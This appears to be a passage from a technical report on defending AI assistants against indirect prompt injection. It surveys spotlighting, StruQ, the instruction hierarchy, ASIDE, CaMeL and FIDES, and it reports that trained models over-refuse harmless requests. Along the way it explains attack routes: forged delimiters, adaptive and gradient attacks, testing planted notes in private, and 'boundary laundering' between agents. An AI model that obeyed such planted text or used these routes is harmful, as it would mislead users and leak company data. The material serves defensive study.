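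Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer, so a normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. This measure suits attacks meant to replace the summary, but it could miss the supplier's attack, which aims for a normal budget with one false sentence in it. The researchers report that a looser measure showed the same trends.

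Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them badly, though GPT-4 still scored well on most of the same tests with encoded text. The researchers therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models, and advised developers to check its effect on their own tasks. A price workbook would need an especially careful check, since one wrongly decoded digit changes a price.

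### Forging the marks

An attacker who learns which delimiters an application uses can type the closing one, then write text that appears to come after the document. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters for this reason. They suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. With a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is:

```
chance of a correct guess = 1 / N^k
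```

Five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possible markers, too many for the supplier to guess in a note written weeks earlier.

Datamarking that only replaces spaces leaves text without spaces unmarked, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting marks at random points between tokens. Encoding can also fail if it uses a cipher that swaps letters, because an attacker could write gibberish that the software would turn into a readable command. According to the researchers, an attacker cannot control the output of base64 in this way.

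The researchers admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted marks every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to the paper, the marks worked mainly by splitting the attack's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens, and the defence would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If so, the defence worked partly because the model failed to recognise the attack, rather than because it learned where the text came from. The explanation may not fully apply to Microsoft's version, which put marks between words and left the words whole.

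Microsoft's figures all come from models released by mid-2023. In January 2026 Yu and colleagues used delimiters as a baseline in their AgentDojo tests of newer open models. A defence that gave the agent only the tools its task required allowed 3 to 6 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks, and delimiters allowed more.

### Training with reserved separators

A chat model receives its context in blocks, and reserved symbols show whether each block comes from the developer, the user or a tool. Providers train models to give some blocks more weight than others. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat logs reinforce this weighting even when nobody intends it, because the assistants in them almost always follow the developer's rules.

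The front end of *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes the developer's prompt and the document as separate inputs, joins them with reserved separators, and removes any text in the document that could imitate those separators. Whoever supplies the document therefore can't end the data block by typing its closing mark.

The researchers then trained a model on two kinds of examples. Ordinary examples had an instruction only in the prompt. Attacked examples also had an instruction in the data, but the correct answer still followed only the prompt. For instance, a model asked whether an email was a sales pitch would learn to answer that question even if the email contained a different request.

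In tests of this defence on Llama and Mistral models, every hand-written attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. One used a second language model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly, and the defence cut its success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. Another searched for effective tokens using the model's gradients, which show how each change to the text affects the answer. The defence cut that attack's success rate only from 97% to 58%. An attacker could not run the gradient attack directly on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

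Chen and colleagues compare their design to the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. The comparison holds for the front end, an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule, but not for the model, which has only learned from examples to ignore instructions after the separator.

### Training with preferred answers

*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes SecAlign, a later method, as training models against injected instructions with preference optimisation. Each training item pairs a poisoned input with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. SecAlign makes the wrong answer less likely as well as training the model on the right one, which is all StruQ does.

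A common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ gain(good answer) − gain(bad answer) ] )
```

The *gain* of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives it and the probability the model gave it before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference between the two gains counts. The loss falls as the good answer's gain rises relative to the bad one's. If both answers become twice as likely, both gains rise by the same amount and the loss doesn't change.

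*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) extends the idea to five levels of authority and weights each violation by its seriousness. A tool result that overrides a platform's safety rules counts as a worse failure than one that overrides a lower-level rule. This makes sense for office work, where emailing out the price list does more harm than ignoring a formatting rule.

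### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ divides text into prompt and data. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024) instead trained a model on the full ranking of developer, user and third-party text. The default prompt they used for comparison put uploaded and retrieved documents at the lowest level, where the supplier's workbook would also belong.

The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that don't. They made separate training data for each case:

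- For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the full request.
- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse when it could not sensibly continue.

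For indirect injection, the team started with examples of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train an attacker model that planted instructions in the search results. The target model then learned to ignore those instructions and give its original answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way resisted attacks better on all the main tests, with a gain of up to 63% on attempts to extract the developer's rules. It also improved on attacks missing from its training data, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than web browsing. Training on the hierarchy worked much better than writing it into the prompt. In two tests, however, the trained model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that were made to resemble attacks. According to *StruQ*, OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

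### Training against an attacker that improves

OpenAI's latest published training method for the hierarchy appeared in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour with a rule that narrows the set of acceptable answers one role at a time:

```
allowed = every possible answer
for each role in order (system, developer, user, tool):
    if some allowed answer also satisfies this role's instructions:
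        keep only the answers that do
    otherwise:
        ignore this role's conflicting instructions
```

The rule may not help with the supplier's note if taken literally. The analyst asks which suppliers the company can order from, and the note contains an instruction to describe one of them as approved. An answer can do both, so the two instructions don't conflict and the rule doesn't require the model to ignore the note. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction found while browsing or using tools as a conflict. Under the newer rule, a company could create the conflict itself by stating in the developer's rules that approval status comes only from procurement's records.

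Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on deliberately simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a certain format. Ordinary code can check whether the model succeeded, so no second model has to judge the answer. An attacking model without safety training writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini then learns from the final message. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

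A model could do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a PIN. The researchers therefore included requests that look forbidden but are allowed, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the trained model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Similarly, an assistant that refused to discuss suppliers would not follow the instructions in the supplier's note, but the analyst would stop using the assistant.

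Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its science and mathematics scores barely changed, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%.

### A different representation for data

Hines and colleagues compare a prompt to an early telephone line, which carried voices and control tones together. Callers learned to make free calls by imitating the tones, and *StruQ* recounts that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right one. Telephone companies eventually solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted a similar separation for language models but saw no straightforward way to achieve it with the usual architectures.

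The method described in *ASIDE* goes some way towards this. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, which is normally the same whoever wrote the word. ASIDE keeps the usual embedding for instructions but rotates it by 90 degrees for data. The software divides the numbers into pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). With an invented embedding of four numbers, the result would be:

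```
"delivery" as an instruction    [ 0.2,  0.5, −0.1,  0.4]
"delivery" as data              [−0.5,  0.2, −0.4, −0.1]
```

Rotating every data token in the same way preserves the distances between them, so words with similar meanings stay close together and the model can reuse most of what it has learned about language. It still needs further training to use the difference between rotated and unrotated tokens. The file's supplier can't undo the rotation by typing a special symbol, because the application rotates everything in the file.

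An earlier design, the *segment embedding*, adds a learned list of numbers to each data token instead of rotating it. In the *ASIDE* experiments, a simple classifier could perfectly tell data from instructions in the first layer of either design. In later layers, the segment embedding's advantage over a standard model faded until the classifier did about equally well on both, while ASIDE kept data and instructions further apart.

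The researchers trained six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary examples that included no attacks. ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points compared with standard models that also had reserved separators and a prompt explaining which text was data. The table gives average attack success rates across the six models.

| Test of indirect injection | Standard model | ASIDE |
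|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in the original study | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, less familiar attacks | 45% | 36% |

On average, segment embeddings hardly improved on the standard models. ASIDE did not help in every case. With Llama 2 13B, for instance, the attack success rate on code tasks rose from 14.8% to 17.3%.

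One experiment gives good reason to think that the rotation itself caused the improvement. The researchers gave a trained ASIDE model the usual, unrotated embeddings for a planted instruction and left everything else the same. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often as it did with rotated embeddings.

The models were small, and each test consisted of a single exchange. In a longer task, the software also has to label text that the assistant wrote earlier as either instructions or data. If it labelled Copilot's infected first-quarter report as an instruction, the rotation would offer no protection.

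### Results on newer models

Tests that use attacks written in advance can make a model look safer than it is. On one such test, OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, which included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of attacks after training, up from 44% before. On another, the outside test CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. The model had no extra defences in either test.

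Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the system and paid bonuses for success. Unlike the fixed tests, the attackers could change their wording after each failure. In one version, a second copy of the model checked each answer and blocked those that broke the rules.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
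| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the new training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with answer checks | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People had to work harder and succeeded less often, which is a real improvement. But the tests used the same simple tasks the model had trained on, such as protecting a PIN, with attacks written for the purpose, and did not involve searching an office's files. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would repeat a false claim from a supplier's workbook.

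Training also changed how well other defences worked. Repeating the developer's instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. Adding such prompts to the trained model reduced its capability more and made it little more robust, and some made it less robust. A developer who added a prompt-based defence to an older model should test it again after switching to a newer one.

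### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that stronger attacks, tailored to each defence, could get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. This applies to labels as well as filters. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily. Checking the answers slowed that rise.

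A lower success rate still reduces harm. In the earlier example, 5% of 12,000 questions a year retrieved the supplier's note, which makes 600 retrievals. If the attack succeeds in 1.5% of them, the expected number of compromised answers is 9. At 0.4%, it is 2.4. These rates come from a different kind of test, so the totals are only illustrative, but the lower rate would leave a company with fewer budgets to correct.

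This reply is weaker if the attacker can test notes in advance. The supplier writes one note, can't see the assistant's answers and will probably never revise it. A more determined attacker could subscribe to the same assistant and test different notes in private. If each had an independent 0.4% chance of working, 250 attempts would give a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. The attacker would then plant that note, which could succeed in the company far more than 0.4% of the time. Private testing is harder if the company uses its own rules and search system, because a note that works in the attacker's account may fail in the company's.

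### What the laboratories expect from training

OpenAI's researchers report progress but don't claim a complete solution. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", and left open whether language models could become robust enough for high-stakes work. Guo and colleagues are more optimistic about training, calling the hierarchy "a powerful mechanism" for improving safety and security together. They suggest using more computing power by training attacker and defender at the same time. They also found that answer checks helped against attackers who adapt, so they don't present training as a replacement for other safeguards.

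The Microsoft researchers behind spotlighting also say it protects imperfectly, and they think a separate channel for instructions is more promising in the long term. Two years later, in its reply to Måløy, Microsoft still asked customers to review what Copilot writes.

According to Panthi and colleagues, the chat box for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, now marks longer pasted passages so that the model can tell them from what the user typed. The change, which appeared in September 2026, implies that Anthropic sees value in giving the model this information directly, but it does not show how far training can reduce injections.

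Microsoft's and OpenAI's statements are compatible with the NCSC's warning that developers may never fully prevent the attack.

### Text that arrives without a label

Labelling works only if the untrusted text is labelled before the model reads it. If a colleague copies rows from the workbook into a chat and asks for a summary, the supplier's note may arrive as part of the user's message. Under OpenAI's hierarchy, the note would then rank above any document the assistant retrieved.

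Panthi and colleagues tested how well models find such a boundary for themselves. They gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in code, prose and technical writing. In each task, the user asked the model to revise some pasted text, then typed a casual comment on the line below that text, such as a remark about sleeping badly. The model was supposed to leave the comment out of the revised text.

Every model sometimes included it, at rates from 7.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.7% for OLMo 2 32B. The next table shows three of the more capable models.

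| Model | Comment on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

Markers helped 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line before the comment did not significantly help any. On 50 programming tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 16 pieces of Python with invalid syntax when it also had the extra instruction, and none with markers alone. In eight of the 16, it had copied the markers into the program.

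Models made more mistakes when the comment matched the style of the pasted text. The rates for the three models in the table rose to between 56% and 65% when a code comment followed code, or a matching remark followed another kind of text. This is worrying for the supplier case because a note that looks like an ordinary workbook remark may be harder to tell from its surroundings.

The study measured the reverse of prompt injection, since the user's words ended up in the document. It involved no attacker, and the comments contained no requests. It still shows that recent models often lose track of who wrote which words when nothing marks the boundary. The researchers had not finished checking for cases their scoring missed, so the true rates could be higher.

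Claude Code's new marks would help with only some pastes. They apply to passages that are longer than 800 characters or have at least a couple of line breaks, so they would have missed 100 of the 300 test passages. A large block of rows from the workbook would probably get a mark, but a single cell containing the supplier's note might not. The marks also can't show who wrote what inside a pasted block, such as a colleague's email that quotes the note.

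### Internal pages with the wrong label

A company might label outside files as untrusted and its own wiki as trusted. If someone then copies a supplier's note onto a wiki page, the note gets the trusted label, and the model has been trained to give more weight to text with that label.

*When Context Gets Root* argues that the better a model follows the instruction hierarchy, the more an attacker gains from a forged label that ranks text too high in it. It cites ChatInject, an attack in which a tool's output imitates the format of a more privileged message, and Phantom, which causes similar confusion with retrieved text. The supplier doesn't have to forge a label, because an employee moves the text and the software applies the wrong one.

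More detailed labels might help, such as labels that rank company policy above a department's wiki and the wiki above suppliers' files, but current models handle such rankings poorly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts among many levels of authority. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% correctly, and GPT-5.4 resolved 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels. The researchers estimate that a model could reach at least 80%, so errors in the test don't explain the gap.

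A company is safer with a few trust levels and a strict rule for assigning them. Any file that contains text from outside the company should keep the lower trust label, even after a colleague or an assistant copies it to an internal page. The model can't enforce that rule because the copy may contain no sign of where the text came from, so software outside the model would have to keep a record of the source.

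### A labelled file that the user wants followed

The opposite mistake is to label the engineer's database runbook only as data when the engineer wants the agent to follow its steps. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions found through browsing or tools, and acknowledged that later versions would need a more refined rule. A model that followed this training perfectly would read the runbook but would not restore the database.

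The engineer could get around the label by pasting the runbook into the chat. Every step would then have the engineer's authority, including a planted one that sends the customer list to an outside address. With ASIDE, the application could represent the runbook as instructions instead of data, but the planted step would then be represented as an instruction too.

The rule in *IH-Challenge* is more flexible, since it lets a model follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the engineer's request. It would allow the genuine steps, but also the planted one unless a higher-ranked instruction ruled it out. An engineer in a hurry to restore a database is unlikely to list everything the agent must not do. The developer could state in advance that no runbook may send data outside the company, but the model would still have to recognise the planted step as a violation. A label makes that more likely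 but does not guarantee it.

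## Enforcing the label outside the model

The developer's ban on sending data outside the company would be more dependable if the model did not have to apply it. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can check the destination and block the call, whether or not the model recognised the planted step in the runbook.

Defences of this kind are designed on the assumption that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, so they limit the consequences. They also restrict legitimate work, because an agent free to take any action for its user could also take any action for an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who accept this restriction and constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

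### Biba's integrity model

The rules behind many of these designs come from military computing. By the 1970s, US military systems had formal rules about who could read a secret. Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, wrote rules to address the risk that untrustworthy data could corrupt something important. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) compares a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food. The supplier's attack is indirect because the supplier can't edit the budget and relies on the finance analyst's assistant, which can edit it and reads the supplier's file.

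In one of Biba's policies, the *low-water mark*, every program and every file has an integrity level. Two rules apply:

```
after a program reads a file:     program's level = min(program's level, file's level)
before a program changes a file:  file's level must be ≤ program's level
```

A program that starts at "high" and reads a "low" file drops to "low", and can then change only low files. The rules apply at every step, so information from a low file can't reach a high one through any chain of programs and intermediate files. A result is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input.

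Biba acknowledged that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program that reads the wrong file can lock itself out of others it needs, and has to restart to recover. An alternative policy forbids such reads. Another lets programs read anything and relies on them to check the data, which may suit a carefully verified program but not a language model.

The general method is *information-flow control*, in which software labels each value, passes the label on to everything derived from that value, and checks the labels before a sensitive action. Labels can track secrecy as well as trust. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across many requests, traces the rules about trust to Biba.

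### CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the contents of files. A *quarantined* model reads the files but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can use that name to have the output displayed without reading it.

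Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who has planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model's plan does not change, but the document goes to the attacker.

DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the process:

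1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.

2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, makes the tool calls. It puts the contents of files into variables that the privileged model never sees.

3. When the plan needs something from a file, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.

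4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it, and passes these tags on to anything derived from the value.

5. Before a tool call, a *policy* checks the tags on the values involved. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they do not themselves grant access to anything. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", so it does not treat planted text as instructions.

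### Running the supplier's workbook through CaMeL

Suppose the finance analyst asks the assistant to pay the supplier €4,200, and the plan takes the bank account from the workbook. The company's policy requires the account for any payment to come from procurement's records. In simplified form, the interpreter would do this:

```
workbook = read_file("supplier_prices.xlsx")        source: supplier
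account  = extract("bank account", workbook)        source: supplier
send_payment(account, 4200)                         refused
```

The amount comes from the analyst, but the account comes from the supplier's file, so the interpreter refuses the payment. It would refuse even if the account were genuine, because the policy checks only the source. A better plan would look up the account in procurement's records.

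A planted instruction to email the company's customer list would also fail. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email, and the plan doesn't include sending one.

Now suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the supplier's terms:

```
workbook = read_file("supplier_prices.xlsx")        source: supplier
summary  = extract("summarise the terms", workbook) source: supplier
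show_to_user(summary)                               allowed
```

The quarantined model reads the note and may write in its summary that the company has approved the supplier. The interpreter labels the summary correctly and shows it to the analyst, because the analyst asked for it and is allowed to read the file. The analyst can therefore receive a false statement even when every part of the system works as designed.

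### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its plan before seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. Its software keeps a label for the planning model's whole context and updates the label as new material arrives.

When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It passes other data to the model directly. The model can read a variable's contents, but this lowers the trust label on its context and restricts what it can do afterwards, much as in Biba's low-water-mark policy.

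The main policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted material alone led to it. A second policy allows the assistant to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A rule can also set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, it might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow text from the web in the body.

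Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from an untrusted file. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to create a calendar event if a recent email requests a meeting:

1. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether there is a request.

2. The planning model sees that answer and decides whether to continue.

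3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading.

A company can choose to trust a yes-or-no answer because, like a typed price field, it cannot contain an instruction, though either one can still be false.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The next table gives the number of successful injections and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

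| System | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four groups, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, FIDES with policy checks completed 50%, and an ordinary agent with the same checks completed 42%. Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowered the label on the context, so the policy blocked the payment. The same problem would arise if an agent were asked to follow an engineer's runbook.

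Some failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still couldn't complete a task that the policy forbids.

The zeros in the table don't include attacks that only changed some text without altering the agent's actions, as the supplier's attack does. Costa and colleagues excluded these when they checked the benchmark's results by hand. The zeros were also obtained by labelling a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company has no such list of targeted fields and would have to work out which ones an attacker could reach.

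In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They attacked each of five models 949 times in each setup.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
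| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL had no policies switched on in this test, so the improvement came from separating the plan from the data. Most of the improvement was on the two models that the attacks fooled most often. The benchmark's attacks are not tailored to GPT-5.5, so its good score without CaMeL doesn't show that it can do without the protection. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

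CaMeL also lowered agents' task completion on AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also takes substantially longer to run, because a task may require the model to write a program, correct its errors and call the quarantined model repeatedly.

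Several newer designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a model that has read untrusted text can still use tools, but the model's label determines which calls the software allows. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeLoT adds a step that verifies a plan before the software runs it.

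### Where tracking stops

Garby and colleagues also found ways to leak information past CaMeL's labels. In one, a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is below some threshold. If the balance is low, CaMeL marks the changed variable as secret. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. The leak concerns secrecy rather than trust, but it shows how easily a tracker can overlook an indirect influence.

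The attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests exploited another gap, which they call *boundary laundering*. They demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL:

1. A user asks for a summary of job applicants, to go to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for the records, which contain a planted instruction.

2. The coordinating agent has a quarantined model summarise the records. Its software still labels the summary as untrusted.

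3. The coordinating agent puts the summary into a message asking a third agent to send it to Julie.

4. The third agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model reads the planted instruction, adds a step to the plan, and emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

No single agent broke its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some request will expose any system of this type with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps text from tools out of the instructions. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, but the change lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

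A shared folder is a similar boundary. One assistant writes a report based on the supplier's workbook, and another reads the report weeks later. If the folder stores the report's text without the label, the report looks to the second assistant like a colleague's work, as happened with the halved figures in Copilot for Word.

### Labels on shared files

For a label to remain useful in a company's files, it has to survive routine office work.

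| What happens to the text | What the software has to do | How the label may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes cells into a wiki page | Attach the workbook's label to the pasted cells | The wiki accepts only the words |
| Someone exports a report to PDF or CSV | Save the label in the file or in a central record | The format has no place for it, or the next program ignores it |
| Several people edit a page | Record everyone who could have written each part | The system keeps only the name of the last editor |
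| An assistant writes a draft | Combine the labels of everything it read | The software doesn't log the sources |

For files with several editors, Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who may have written the content. If text from one file goes into another, the software joins the two lists:

```
workbook     {supplier, buyer}
budget       {buyer, analyst}
new budget   {supplier, buyer, analyst}
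```

A policy could then forbid using the budget to authorise a payment unless the list contains only employees. This is more cautious than recording who wrote each sentence, but it doesn't depend on a model to identify the author.

The label also has to apply when an assistant rewords the text. FIDES handles this by treating everything in a model's context as a possible influence on its answer. FIDES cannot track text that a colleague retypes, or that an assistant processes in a program that doesn't track labels.

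Some of these gaps are easier to investigate afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for signs that a source influenced an agent through rewording, the agent's decisions, or a memory saved in an earlier session. In the paper's 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint substantially outperformed FIDES at tracing data from a source to a sensitive action. It works offline, so it could help investigators connect a false budget to the workbook but could not stop the analyst from receiving the budget.

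Some products keep a limited record of origin. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the company adds signed metadata to images from its Gemini 3 Pro Image model. The metadata follows the C2PA industry standard and gives a verifiable history of the image. Copilot records changes to its memories in a company's audit logs. Neither feature would mark a wiki paragraph as coming from a supplier's spreadsheet.

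### False statements with accurate labels

Limits on actions can't keep an answer accurate, because the software checks only whether an action is allowed. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would still send that summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the text of a message to come from trusted sources. If that policy applied to every answer, the assistant couldn't summarise a supplier's file at all.

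A less restrictive option is to show the label with the answer. Biba described a similar policy for audits, which forbids nothing but records the lowest integrity level of any information that could have affected a file. The analyst would still read that the company has approved the supplier, but would also see a notice beside the sentence that it may depend on the supplier's own workbook. The notice would give them a reason to check procurement's records.

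A single label for the whole answer would be less helpful. Prices, delivery times and approval status would all have the same warning, although only the first two should come from the supplier. The company could have ordinary software fill in the approval status separately:

```
Prices and delivery times    supplier's workbook
Approval status              NOT APPROVED (procurement's records)
```

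The model could still write a false sentence elsewhere in the answer, but the analyst would see the correct status. If an assistant later tried to change the supplier's status in the ordering system, software could check the label and refuse the change because the claim came from the supplier. It could do so even if the claim had first passed through a summary and a budget.

### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

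Biba's rule only ever lowers a level, so low labels tend to spread. Suppose 10% of the passages in a company's index include text from outside, and an assistant uses 20 passages for an answer. If the passages are a random sample, the chance that at least one includes outside text is:

```
1 − 0.9^20 = 88%
```

If employees save those answers as reports and the reports are added to the index, the label spreads further. Once half of the passages come from such reports, nearly every new answer is labeled untrusted. A policy that blocks every action based on untrusted text would then block almost every action, and users would soon stop reading a warning that appears on every answer.

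Early secrecy rules had a similar effect in the other direction. Someone writing a secret report might look up a spelling in a shared dictionary, and the system would then classify the dictionary as secret. In 1977 Biba warned that careless use could leave every program and file at the lowest level that any of them had touched. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the modern version "label explosion".

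If the software labels each cell instead of the whole workbook, a budget that uses only the prices doesn't inherit a label from the remarks column. FIDES limits the spread of labels by keeping untrusted values in variables, which the planning model can use without reading them. Costa and colleagues also cite a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone.

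*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing the labels "trusted" and "untrusted" with an estimate of how much information from each source an answer contains. A budget that took one price from the workbook would get a weaker warning than one that copied a page. The amount of information may be a poor measure of danger, since the supplier's false statement is only one sentence long.

### Who may raise a label

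Someone has to be able to raise a label. Otherwise, a buyer who checked the supplier's prices against a signed quote could not make the checked prices usable. The assistant should not raise labels itself, because planted text could cause it to do so.

Garby and colleagues include an explicit command, *endorse*, that marks untrusted data as trusted without changing its secrecy label. A programmer has to write it into the program, so an auditor can find each place where this happens. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, which can accept short answers such as "yes" without a separate step. Someone reading the log later may be unable to tell whether accepting a particular answer was intended or a mistake.

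In the supplier case, a reasonable rule is that the department responsible for a fact may endorse it. The buyer can endorse a price, but only procurement's approval team can endorse a statement that the supplier passed its checks. Both should endorse individual values, because endorsing the whole workbook would also raise the label on the note in the unused column. An endorsement should apply only to the version the person checked, so it ends if someone edits the value.

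*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures could justify some exceptions. For example, an agent might trust a software manual more if it is signed by the team that maintains the software. Signatures would not help with the supplier's workbook, since a genuine signature doesn't make the note true. A March 2026 survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, lists rules for safely relaxing labels as an open problem.

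### What approval by a person costs

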